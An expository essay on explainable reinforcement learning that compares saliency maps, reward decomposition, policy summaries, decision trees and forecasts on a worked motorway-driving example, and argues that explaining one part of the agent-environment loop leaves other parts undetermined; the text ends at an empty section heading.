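# Explaining the whole agent-environment loop in reinforcement learning

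## The parts of the loop and the methods that explain them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation and takes an action, and its environment returns a new situation and a number, the reward. This cycle, called the agent-environment loop, repeats many thousands of times as the agent learns to make its total reward as large as possible. Such agents play video games and board games better than people do, and they drive cars in simulators.

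Most current agents store what they have learned in a deep neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's weights why the agent took an action. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to supply such reasons. Its methods nearly always explain one part of the loop, such as the features of the scene that influenced the agent or the reward it expected. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that this is not enough for a task as complex as driving, and they call for explanations that cover several parts together. To judge that argument, one needs to know what the parts are and what a person learns from each existing method.

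### One step on the motorway

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained several agents to drive a car on a simulated motorway where slow traffic keeps to the right. At each step, the agent received 25 numbers describing its state and picked one of five actions: lane left, lane right, faster, slower or idle. Depending on the agent, it earned points for speeding up, changing lanes or being in the right-most lane. A crash took away 3 points and ended the drive, which otherwise lasted 80 steps.

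The usual mathematical description of such a loop is a Markov decision process, which has five ingredients:

- $S$, the set of states. A state is everything the agent has to go on at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of the nearby vehicles.
- $A$, the set of actions.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the transition dynamics: the probability that the environment moves to state $s'$ after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Whether the driver behind brakes or keeps coming belongs here.
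- $R(s, a)$, the reward function, which assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A single video frame is not a Markov state because it does not show speed. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, therefore gave their Pac-Man agents the last four frames of the game as one state.

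The agent's policy, $\pi$, is its rule for choosing an action in each state. What the policy should maximise is the discounted sum of rewards from now on:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i r_{t+i}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 90 per cent of its face value; with $\gamma = 0.9$ it counts for about 35 per cent, which makes for a short-sighted driver. The Q-value of an action is the average of this sum if the agent takes the action now and follows its policy afterwards:

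$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\; a_t = a\,\right]$$

An agent that knows its Q-values can act by taking the action with the largest one, $\pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$. It starts without knowing $P$ or $R$, so it has to estimate the Q-values from experience. In Q-learning, the standard procedure, the agent moves its estimate for the action it just took a little towards the reward it received plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. A deep Q-network does this with a neural network that has one output per action. Other agents train the policy, called the "actor", directly, often alongside a second output, the "critic", that estimates how good the current state is.

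The car is now behind a slow lorry, and a faster car is coming up in the lane to the left. For simplicity, the car has only two actions, staying in lane and changing lane. The designer has kept three kinds of reward separate: one for making progress, one for keeping to the proper lane, and a negative one for collisions. The figures below are invented Q-values for this state.

| Action | Progress | Lane | Collision | Total |
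|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Change lane | 6 | 1 | −2 | 5 |

The agent compares 5 with 4 and pulls out. An ordinary agent has only the last column, and even someone who could see it would learn little, because each total combines the effects of the reward function, the transition dynamics, the discount factor and the agent's own future behaviour. A passenger who asks why the car pulled out could be asking several different questions, and the methods differ in which of these they can answer.

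### How the surveys divide the field

Qing and colleagues sort the methods into four groups by the part of the process each one explains. Methods that explain the agent model show the rule the agent uses to decide, for instance by turning a neural network into a decision tree. Reward-explaining methods break the reward into meaningful amounts, as in the table above. State-explaining methods show which features of the situation influenced the decision, typically with a saliency map, a picture with the influential regions coloured in. Task-explaining methods split a long job into subtasks so that an observer can see which one the agent is working on. Qing and colleagues consider it currently too difficult to make the whole process explainable at once, which is why researchers have explained its parts separately.

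This scheme has no separate group for the transition dynamics. Qing and colleagues put methods that forecast what will happen next under state, as "future prediction". They fit awkwardly there because a forecast of what the car behind will do, for example, is about how the environment behaves, whereas the other methods in that group mostly explain which inputs influence the agent.

Other surveys give more space to the dynamics. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sort methods under three headings. The first, feature importance, covers the immediate context of single actions. The second, the learning process and the decision process, covers influential training experience and components such as reward. It includes a subgroup for methods that learn a model of the transition dynamics and build explanations from it, although the survey leaves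 out papers that explain only the environment. The third, the policy level, covers long-term behaviour. Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, summarise a survey by Glanois and colleagues that lists interpretable models of transitions and rewards alongside interpretable inputs and interpretable policies. Krajna and colleagues themselves prefer to sort methods by the number of time steps and actions that affect the current decision.

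The most recent and by far the largest of these reviews, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), covers more than 250 papers and finds no consensus on how to classify them. It classifies methods first by what they explain (a whole policy, one sequence of interactions, or one action) and then by how they explain it. It puts human-readable versions of the decision process, including its dynamics, in the policy category.

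The schemes classify one robotic system in three different ways. In 2019, Beyret and colleagues built a robotic manipulation agent in which an upper level sets sub-goals for a lower one. Qing and colleagues list it under task, Milani and colleagues list it under reward because it displays a separate map of Q-values for each subtask, and Saulières classifies it as an interpretable policy. A method's category is therefore a poor guide to what a passenger would learn from it.

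Explanations in any of these schemes can be local or global. A local explanation concerns one decision, such as a particular lane change, while a global explanation concerns the agent's behaviour across many states, such as how it generally deals with slow vehicles. Surveys also distinguish intrinsic explanations, where the designer builds the agent so that people can read it, from post-hoc ones, which someone computes for a finished agent.

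### Saliency maps

A saliency map is local and usually post-hoc. The most intuitive way to make one is perturbation, which means altering a small part of the image and measuring how much the agent's output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) applies this method to agents that play Atari games from the screen.

1. Choose a pixel $(i,j)$ and blur the frame around it. The blurred version is $\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot (1-M) + A(I_t) \odot M$. Here $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, $M$ is a soft round mask centred on the pixel, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.
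2. Feed the agent the spoiled frame in place of the original, leaving all earlier frames alone.
3. Compare the raw scores that the policy network gives the actions before and after. The saliency of the pixel is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$, half the squared distance between the two sets of scores.
4. Repeat for every fifth pixel in each direction, enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the screen, and lay it over the frame as a colour.

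Applying the same steps to the critic's estimate gives a second map, which shows what mattered for judging the state rather than choosing the action. Greydanus and colleagues blurred the region because covering it with a grey square would add edges and colour that the network may react to. Blurring the ball in Pong only makes its position less certain.

Suppose the motorway agent sees the road as an image, and blurring a vehicle makes the network respond as if the vehicle were gone. Blurring the lorry raises the progress term for staying in lane from 2 to 6 and its total from 4 to 8, while the total for changing lane remains at 5. The squared measure, taken over both totals, is $\tfrac{1}{2}(4^2 + 0^2) = 8$. Blurring the car coming up on the left changes the collision term for changing lane from −2 to 0, which raises that total from 5 to 7 and gives a measure of $\tfrac{1}{2}(0^2 + 2^2) =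 2$. The lorry is therefore four times as bright as the car on the map.

A saliency map depends on which of the agent's outputs is measured. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares four perturbation-based techniques on agents that output Q-values. The techniques differ in how they alter the image (a covered patch, a blur, many random masks) and in how they score the result. With covered patches, the score is in effect the fall in the Q-value, $q(I) - q(I')$. When this score is applied only to the value of changing lane, the lorry gets 0, because hiding it leaves that value at 5, and the approaching car gets −2. The lorry therefore no longer appears on the map, although the agent and the scene haven't changed.

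Relevance propagation scores each pixel's contribution to a Q-value without altering the image. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) devised it for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, and Huber and colleagues adapted it to deep Q-networks. The method starts with the Q-value of the action in question, here 5, and treats it as relevance to share out. Each unit passes its relevance back to the units that fed it in the layer below, until the relevance reaches the pixels. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes the simplest sharing rule, in which a unit receives more relevance the more active it was and the stronger its connection. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the original Q-value.

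Huber and colleagues start from a variant that counts only positive contributions. If unit $j$ had activation $a_j$ and a connection of weight $w_{jk}$ to unit $k$, then

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{(a_j w_{jk})^{+}}{\sum_{j'} (a_{j'} w_{j'k})^{+}}\, R_k$$

where the plus sign turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose three units contributed 4.5, 1.5 and −1 to the output of 5. The first then receives three quarters of the relevance, 3.75, the second 1.25 and the third nothing. On Pac-Man this rule lit up nearly every object on the screen. Huber and colleagues therefore changed it for the later convolutional layers, the layers that scan the image for local patterns: there each unit hands everything to its single largest contributor, so in the example the first unit would receive all 5. Their maps became much more selective and concentrated on the area around the player. But the agent had not changed,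 only the rule for drawing the map, so a tidy map is not in itself a sign of an agent with tidy attention.

Either technique can show a passenger which things on the road made a difference, but not what kind of difference they made. A lorry could appear bright whether the agent seeks progress or tries to keep away from lorries. Experiments on the agent are also needed to establish whether the bright regions really drove its decision.

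### Reward decomposition

The three middle columns of the lorry table are a reward decomposition. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed it as a form of explanation after others had used it to speed up learning. Before training, the designer splits the reward into types, $R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a)$. The agent then learns a separate Q-function for each type, and acts on their sum:

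$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a), \qquad \pi(s) = \arg\max_a \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

In a deep network, the separate Q-functions can share most of their layers and split only near the output. The agent uses their sum to choose an action, so each Q-function is part of the decision, unlike a map drawn afterwards.

To explain a preference, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract one row of the table from the other. Changing lane beats staying by 4 on progress but loses by 1 on lane and by 2 on collision, a net advantage of 1. This "reward difference explanation" shows the passenger what the car traded off. With ten or more reward types the list becomes hard to read, so they also define a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation. It first takes the smallest set of advantages that outweighs the total disadvantage, here 1 + 2 = 3. Progress alone, at 4, is enough. It then takes the smallest set of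 disadvantages that makes every one of those advantages necessary, meaning that if any were removed, the rest would not outweigh these disadvantages. Since progress is the only advantage, either disadvantage would do, and the method picks the larger, collision. The passenger reads that the expected gain in progress outweighed the expected loss on collision.

That is correct and easier to absorb than the full list. It also makes the decision look less close than it was, since it shows 4 against 2 and the full account has 4 against 3.

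The meaning of each component's value depends on how the agent learns it. In the earlier Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), each component updates towards its own best next action. The progress component would then record the progress of a car that drives for progress alone from the next step on, which is not how the agent drives. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead use an update in which all components assume the same next action, the one with the highest total value. They prove that this update converges to the best policy and to the correct value of every component when the agent stores its values in a table.

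Their test on a small grid of cliffs, gold and treasure shows what can go wrong otherwise. An HRA agent standing directly below the treasure kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Because taking the treasure would end the episode, its gold component had counted the gold the agent could still collect towards the value of every move except the one to the treasure. Septon and colleagues trained their motorway agents with HRA, so their reward bars show the quantities whose sum determined the action, but these may be inaccurate forecasts of what the car will go on to collect.

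Someone has to divide the reward sensibly before training starts, and the labels are only as informative as that division. Qing and colleagues add that people without a background in reinforcement learning may find reward explanations hard to understand, and so hard to check.

### Strategy summaries

Everything so far concerns a single moment behind a lorry. Someone deciding whether to ride in the car wants to know how it drives in general, but cannot watch every journey it might make. A strategy summary is a handful of short clips that represent the car's overall behaviour. Choosing the clips is difficult. Huber and colleagues give the example of a video in which a car cruises along an uninterrupted highway, which shows almost nothing about what the car does when another vehicle cuts in or when there is road construction.

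Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced the selection method that most later work uses. It scores each state by how much hangs on the choice of action there, measured as the gap between the best and the worst Q-value:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The algorithm runs the agent in simulation, computes this score at every step, and keeps a short list of clips. Any state can enter until the list is full. After that, a state enters only if its score is higher than the lowest on the list, and its clip replaces the lowest-scoring one. Each clip includes what happened shortly before and after the chosen state, because a single second of driving is hard to interpret without context. In the original experiments, the list held 5 clips drawn from 50 simulated games. Each clip had 40 states, 10 of them after the important one. After picking a clip, the algorithm waits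 50 states before picking another so that clips do not overlap.

The most important moments in a game often look alike, so a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, is designed to avoid showing five versions of the same scene. It compares each new state with the most similar one already on the list and replaces that one if the new state scores higher. This can leave room for lower-scoring scenes of a different kind.

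For the lorry, the score is 5 − 4 = 1. The choice makes little difference, so an emergency stop would almost certainly replace this scene in the highlights. But the score depends on which actions are available. If the car could also accelerate into the back of the lorry, with a Q-value of −20, the gap between the best and worst actions would rise to 25. The scene would then become a highlight, even though the choice between the best two actions would matter as little as before. Septon and colleagues used this gap for the motorway. For Pac-Man they used the gap between the best and second-best actions, which would stay at 1 in the lorry example.

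A summary shows a passenger what the car does when a lot is at stake, but leaves them to work out why. It also relies on the agent's own estimates of the stakes. If the agent has wrongly learned that little can go wrong in fog, its Q-values for different actions in fog will be close together, and the summary will tend to leave fog out.

### Policies as decision trees

A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the state, with an action at the end of each branch. For the motorway, one branch might end in a lane change if the answer to three questions is yes: is there a vehicle less than 40 metres ahead, is it slower than this car, and is the left lane clear for 30 metres behind? The whole tree is a global explanation, and the path the car has just followed through it is a local one.

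Some methods grow the tree during training. In one that Milani and colleagues describe, asking a question about a feature is itself an action that the agent can take, so it learns which questions are worth asking on the way to a decision. More often, researchers first train a neural network and then fit a tree that imitates it. The network serves as the expert: it labels states with the actions it would take, and the tree learns to reproduce the labels. Mistakes do not all cost the same, so the best-known method of this kind, VIPER, concentrates on critical states. It samples its training examples according to

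$$V^{\pi}(s) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the value of following the network's policy from state $s$. For an agent that always takes its highest-valued action, $V^{\pi}(s)$ is simply the highest Q-value, and the expression turns into the HIGHLIGHTS importance score. One method uses the gap to decide what a person should watch, the other to decide what a tree should get right. In the two-action lorry state the gap is only 1, so an imitating tree has little incentive to copy the network faithfully there.

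A passenger can read a tree to find out under what conditions the car changes lane. If the tree is the policy or matches it closely, the passenger can also work out what the car would have done in cases that have not come up, such as a gap of 50 metres. Milani and colleagues point out that when a tree only imitates a network, the network may behave differently from the tree, above all in situations that the example runs did not include. Standard trees test one feature at a time. A driving rule such as "less than three seconds from impact" combines distance and closing speed, so the tree has to approximate it with a series of single-feature tests unless someone supplies the combined feature. The tree also leaves out reward, so it doesn't explain what pulling out is meant to achieve.

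### Subtasks and forecasts

People would usually describe the manoeuvre as overtaking, rather than as "lane left". Hierarchical agents have something like that description built in, because a high-level controller picks a subtask and low-level controllers carry it out through the basic actions. On the motorway, the upper level might choose between "follow" and "overtake". If it chooses "overtake", the lower level moves the car left, speeds up, passes the lorry and moves back. In some systems, the upper level outputs its instructions in plain English, which an observer can read.

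Qing and colleagues describe a Minecraft agent in which each new level of skill builds on the one beneath. One component gives instructions to the older skills, a second can choose basic actions directly, and a third switches between the two, so an observer can see whether the agent is reusing a skill it already had.

This explanation tells the passenger what the lane change is part of, and Qing and colleagues judge such explanations easy for non-experts to follow. However, it doesn't quantify why "overtake" was chosen over "follow" in this state, since it omits the margin of 5 over 4. Hierarchical policies were developed to improve performance on tasks that break down into parts, rather than to explain decisions. Saulières counts 20 works on them in the survey, 12 of which focus on making the policy interpretable.

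A passenger who looks in the mirror may want to know what the car predicts will happen next. The collision figure of −2 depends on a prediction about the driver coming up on the left, but neither the reward bars nor any of the other methods so far shows that prediction. The forecasting methods that Qing and colleagues classify under state address this. The simplest runs the agent forward in a simulator from the present state, but errors build up when the environment is partly random. Yau and colleagues (2020) had the agent learn its Q-values together with a map of the states it predicts it will visit after each action, using the same kind of update for both. Such a map would show whether the car predicts that in a few seconds it will be past the lorry or still alongside it.

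Cruz and colleagues reduce the forecast to the probability of completing the task and use it to compare actions. In an example that Milani and colleagues quote, the chosen action has an 85 per cent chance of success and the alternative has 38 per cent. This is easy to grasp, but it leaves out the sequence of events. A passenger told that changing lane succeeds 85 per cent of the time still does not know whether the other 15 per cent are missed exits or crashes.

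## Why explaining one part leaves the others undetermined

Qing and colleagues argue for multi-part explanations in a single paragraph. They say that the parts a method leaves unexplained stay opaque even to experts, which makes its explanations unconvincing where safety is at stake. They give no derivation or experiment to support this.

The argument for explaining the whole loop depends on two claims. The first is that a person cannot work out the rest of the loop from one part. If a complete account of the policy also determined the reward and the transition dynamics, explaining the policy would be enough. The second is that people's questions about a self-driving car depend on more than one part of the loop. Much of the first claim can be settled mathematically, while the second depends on who is asking and what they want to know.

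There is some reason to expect the first claim to hold. In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vouros (2023) notes that a deep reinforcement learning system can contain several intertwined models, such as a policy and a model of the reward, and that each may affect the outcome.

### What a collision value of −2 can mean

In the lorry example, the reward bars showed a collision value of −2 for changing lane. This is an expected value, so many combinations of risk and penalty could produce it. Ignoring discounting, a 20 per cent risk of a penalty of 10 gives −2, and so does a 2 per cent risk of a penalty of 100. Two agents with these different estimates would have identical reward bars, and both would change lane.

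Suppose rain adds 5 percentage points to the risk, and both agents learn this. The first agent's collision value becomes 25 per cent of −10, or −2.5. Its total for changing lane falls from 5 to 4.5, which is still higher than the 4 for staying, so it changes lane. The second agent's collision value becomes 7 per cent of −100, or −7. Its total for changing lane falls from 5 to 0, so it stays behind the lorry. A passenger who had seen only the original bars could not have known which agent was driving.

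Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, put this in general form. The map of predicted states mentioned earlier, which they call a belief map, records how often the agent expects to meet each later state and action, with later visits discounted. Writing the map as $H$, the Q-value is

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} H_{s,a}(s',a')\, R(s',a')$$

$H$ contains the expectations and $R$ contains the preferences. The Q-value combines them into a single sum, so many pairs of $H$ and $R$ give the same Q-value.

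Yau and colleagues also prove that nobody can, in general, recover the expected states from the Q-values after training. In their example, a path forks, and each branch leads to a state where the better action gives a reward of 2 and the worse one gives 1. Both first moves therefore have a Q-value of 2, so the Q-values don't show which branch the agent expects to take. The proof applies to Q-values alone. Someone who also has a simulator can run the agent and observe which states it reaches, but these may differ from the states it learned to expect, for example because the simulator doesn't match the training environment.

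Publishing the penalty for a crash removes much of the ambiguity. Septon and colleagues deducted 3 points for a crash, so a collision value of −0.3 would amount to 0.1 discounted crashes. The timing would still be unknown. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same value fits either a 10 per cent chance of crashing at once or a 29 per cent chance of crashing ten steps later.

Even knowing the exact risk may not be enough if the reward depends on how an action turns out. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that in this case the Q-values fix only the average reward over the possible next states. With a 20 per cent risk of a crash, an agent that loses 10 for a crash and gets nothing otherwise averages −2, as does one that loses 30 for a crash and gains 5 for a near miss. If better brakes cut the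 risk to 10 per cent, the first scheme averages −1 and the second +1.5, so under the second the agent would now gain on average by taking the risk. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the dynamics have changed, a reward that fits the old Q-values can have any average under the new dynamics. The problem disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action, as in the simpler definition of $R(s,a)$.

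### The motorcycle that the sensors missed

All of this assumes that the agent has observed the road correctly. Suppose the car coming up on the left hides a motorcycle from the sensors. The agent computes each bar from its observation $o$, as $Q_c(o,a)$, so if the observation is the same with or without the motorcycle, every bar is the same too. If hidden motorcycles were common in training, the −2 will include an allowance for them, but the allowance is the same whether or not one is there.

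Splitting the reward more finely doesn't show that the sensors missed the motorcycle. A saliency map doesn't either, because the image contains no motorcycle to blur. A map does help when the motorcycle is in the image but the network ignores it, since blurring the motorcycle then leaves the output unchanged and it stays dark on the map. The reward bars could be identical in the two cases, even though the first calls for a better sensor and the second for more training. Detecting what the sensors missed requires comparing the observation with the road itself.

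### A readable policy and the rewards behind it

The policy may be a better part to explain. Suppose the car runs on a decision tree that anyone can read, with no network behind it to misrepresent. Could a reader work out from the tree what the agent was rewarded for?

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers rewards from behaviour, have long known that behaviour usually doesn't determine the reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list some simple reasons. If every action earned the same reward, every policy would be optimal, including the one observed. Doubling all rewards doesn't change which policies are optimal. Two quite different rewards can also make the same behaviour optimal.

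A less obvious case comes from a trick for faster learning. Designers often add bonuses that guide the agent towards its goal, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses leave the best policy unchanged. Give each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and add to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$

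$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Adding a potential-based bonus to the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potentials are. Any other kind of bonus may change which policies are optimal, and ruling this out requires knowing more about the environment.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on this result, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a bicycle with four possible positions in a row and a goal to the right of the last one. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which gives 100, and rewards are not discounted. The designer could add a flat bonus of 3 for each move to the right, or give the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and the goal a potential of 9.

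| Reward scheme | Move right | Move left | Right and back again | From first position straight to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| Flat bonus of 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 106 |
| Potentials | 2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

With the flat bonus, the bicycle earns 1 point every time it goes right and comes back, so it scores more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. With the potentials, it loses on the way left whatever it gained on the way right. Every route from the first position to the goal earns 9 points more than it did originally, so the routes rank in the same order. The best policy is still to ride right all the way, as it was under the original scheme. A person who reads that policy cannot tell whether the agent earned points for progress or only for arriving.

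Adding the shaping term doesn't change which action is best, because it lowers all Q-values in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$. If the state behind the lorry had a potential of 3, the totals of 4 and 5 would become 1 and 2, and pulling out would still be better by 1.

Watching the agent learn may not help either. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as one that has no shaping rewards but starts from different Q-values. For a broad class of policies, the two agents can't be told apart by their behaviour.

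Two rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping have the same best policy under any transition dynamics, so this ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of what the car will do, even if the road changes. Rewards that agree only on the present road are more troublesome. On a motorway where the left lane is always faster, a car rewarded for speed and a car rewarded for being in the left lane will both move left at every opportunity. If roadworks then slow the left lane and both cars are retrained there, the first will keep right and the second will stay in the slow left lane. Skalse and colleagues show that an optimal policy determines the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions best under the given dynamics and discount factor, so we can't infer from the policy which of these two rewards a car was trained on.

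Observing the agent under more than one set of conditions narrows down the rewards that could explain its behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao et al., 2021) studies agents that maximise reward while keeping their actions somewhat random. Seeing such agents' policies under two suitably different sets of dynamics, or two discount factors, fixes the reward up to a constant. But the observer has to know the dynamics in both cases, so inferring the reward from the policy requires information about another part of the loop.

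### What the agent learned from a known reward

Predicting the behaviour from the reward is no easier than inferring the reward from the behaviour. In a 1998 experiment that Klassen quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Randløv and Alstrøm knew the reward function because they had written it, but its consequences only became clear in combination with the way a bicycle moves.

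Someone who worked through both the reward and the dynamics could have predicted the circles. But that calculation gives the behaviour of an ideal agent, and a trained one may have learned something else. Yau and colleagues compare two agents that play the same simplified game of blackjack. One is well trained. The other learned from a small, fixed store of past hands and plays worse. When the player has 7 points and the dealer shows a 5, the weaker agent's belief map gives a higher chance of eventually going bust after taking a card than the well-trained agent's does, so the weaker agent stops early. The rules and rewards are the same for both agents, so they cannot explain why the two play differently.

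This is a small demonstration. Belief maps are guaranteed to match the Q-values when an agent stores its values in a table, but not when it uses a deep network. The maps are also easiest to read when there are few states. But the gap between reward and learning is unlikely to shrink in a larger problem, where an agent sees a smaller fraction of the possible situations.

### States that normal driving never produces

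An agent's policy also determines which states it encounters. If a car always keeps a two-second gap, records of its driving don't show what it would do half a second behind a lorry. An explanation based on ordinary drives, as most strategy summaries and imitation trees are, therefore draws only on the states that this policy produces.

Average scores can hide the problem. Suppose one state in 200 is an emergency, and a decision tree that imitates a neural network picks the wrong action in every emergency and the right one everywhere else. The tree still agrees with the network 99.5 per cent of the time. VIPER reduces this risk by emphasising critical states, but only those that appear in its sample.

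The same holds for inferring preferences. Skalse and colleagues show that even unlimited recordings of an optimal agent leave the rewards in unvisited states almost unconstrained. The only requirement is that the agent must not gain by leaving the states it usually visits. A flawless record of normal driving therefore fits an agent with nearly any priorities in an emergency, provided that it has no incentive to cause one, though another driver's mistake could still cause one.

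### Where one part does determine another

However, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) notes that any one of the environment, the agent's goal and its policy can be worked out from the other two. Planning derives a policy from the environment and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from the environment and a policy. The paper adds the remaining case by proving that the policy of a sufficiently capable agent, one that can pursue many goals on request, contains an approximate model of the transition dynamics.

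The proof works by giving the agent choices. To estimate how often the driver behind brakes when the car pulls out, one could set this goal: either press button A and then have him brake at most $k$ times in the next 50 attempts, or press button B and have him brake more than $k$ times. A competent agent goes for the more likely alternative, and the button shows which one that is. Repeating the question with larger values of $k$ until the agent switches buttons gives an estimate of the probability. If the agent can handle goals with up to $n$ steps and its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, the error for a true probability $P$ is at most

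$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the estimated probability of an event is accurate to within about 8 percentage points if the true probability is 20 per cent, and to within about 3 if it is 2 per cent. That would be enough to distinguish the two readings of the collision value, but not to distinguish a 2 per cent risk from no risk. Serious crashes are also rare transitions, which Richens and colleagues note an imperfect agent need not have learned at all.

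In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the dynamics were recovered with a low average error even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) has since extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe.

This is an exception to the claim that one part never determines another, but it does not cover the car behind the lorry, because a driving agent trained on one fixed reward cannot pursue other goals on request. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is false if a crash permanently ends the drive. Richens and colleagues also prove that the policy contains no usable information about the probabilities if the agent cares only about the immediate result of an action. Where the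 theorem does apply, extracting the model requires an algorithm, and the theorem does not establish whether the agent uses that model to plan.

### When a transparent policy is enough

The first claim mostly holds. The second is easier to dispute, because an explanation answers a question, and many questions concern only one part. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), for example, uses separate procedures to answer what an agent intends, how it plans to achieve it and why it acted. A passenger who wants to know whether the car will pull out behind the next lorry needs to know the policy, but not which of many compatible rewards produced it.

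*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the best-known argument for using one transparent model instead of adding explanations to a black box. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be the same model, so the black box would be unnecessary. An explanation that matches it 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the user does not know when. A transparent model can also be as accurate as a black box. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 inputs, but according to Rudin a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts just as well.

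On this view, adding reward bars to a saliency map gives the passenger more to take in and two explanations, either of which may be wrong. A short decision tree that actually drives the car would be better than both.

It is less certain how far this carries over to reinforcement learning, since Rudin's examples are mostly single predictions. It has worked on small problems. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin and colleagues (2021) show a decision tree that balances a pole on a cart using four measurements. A plot of its rules clearly shows that the policy treats left and right differently, although the task is symmetrical. But at the time they knew of no general method for producing interpretable deep reinforcement learning agents that perform well.

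In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) turned neural networks into small programs on a large scale and judged them by proxies for how easily a person could work out the action from the state. No type of program offered the best compromise between readability and performance on every task. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) add that a tree policy must also be compact enough to read and simulate, and they study ways to prune it. The objection is therefore strong when the state consists of a few meaningful numbers, as on the simulated motorway, but weaker for a car that drives from camera images, where someone must first explain how the pixels become "left lane clear".

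Qing and colleagues' conclusion is too broad, then. A single transparent part can be sufficient for predicting actions. But Rudin uses "explanation" to mean an account of how a model works, as opposed to how the world works, and some important questions about a driving agent involve both. One is why it failed. Take the earlier tree, which checks that the left lane is clear for 30 metres behind. The car pulls out and a motorcycle hits it. Anyone can see which branch the car followed, and that branch is compatible with several causes:

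- The sensors missed the motorcycle, so the lane only appeared to be clear. The engineers need to fix the sensors.
- The motorcycle was 35 metres back and the sensors measured this correctly. A gap of 30 metres was safe in the slower traffic of the training simulator, so the simulator needs faster traffic.
- The simulator was realistic, but the penalty for a collision was too small compared with the reward for progress. The reward needs changing.
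- The reward and the simulator were both fine, and training stopped before the agent had learned a safe distance.

The tree is the same in all four cases, so an investigator can't choose between them from the policy alone. The investigator also needs the sensor log, the training traffic, the reward function or the agent's learned estimates, which is still much less than a complete explanation of the loop.

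If the engineers leave the policy alone and the weather turns icy, the tree still gives the car's action in any state that its features can describe, but it does not show whether the car will skid. If they retrain the agent with a higher penalty for collisions, the old tree no longer reliably predicts even the next action. Predicting the new policy requires knowing the reward, the transition dynamics, and roughly how well the agent will learn from them.

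## Tests on trained agents: does an explanation of one part predict behaviour?

Suppose a saliency map suggests that the car pulled out because of the lorry. Researchers can check this by moving the lorry in the simulator and seeing whether the car still pulls out. They have run many such tests on trained agents, mostly in video games, by changing the input, the game or the network. Some explanations were wrong about their own part of the loop. Others were right, but the obvious prediction from them failed.

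### Three claims about Atari agents

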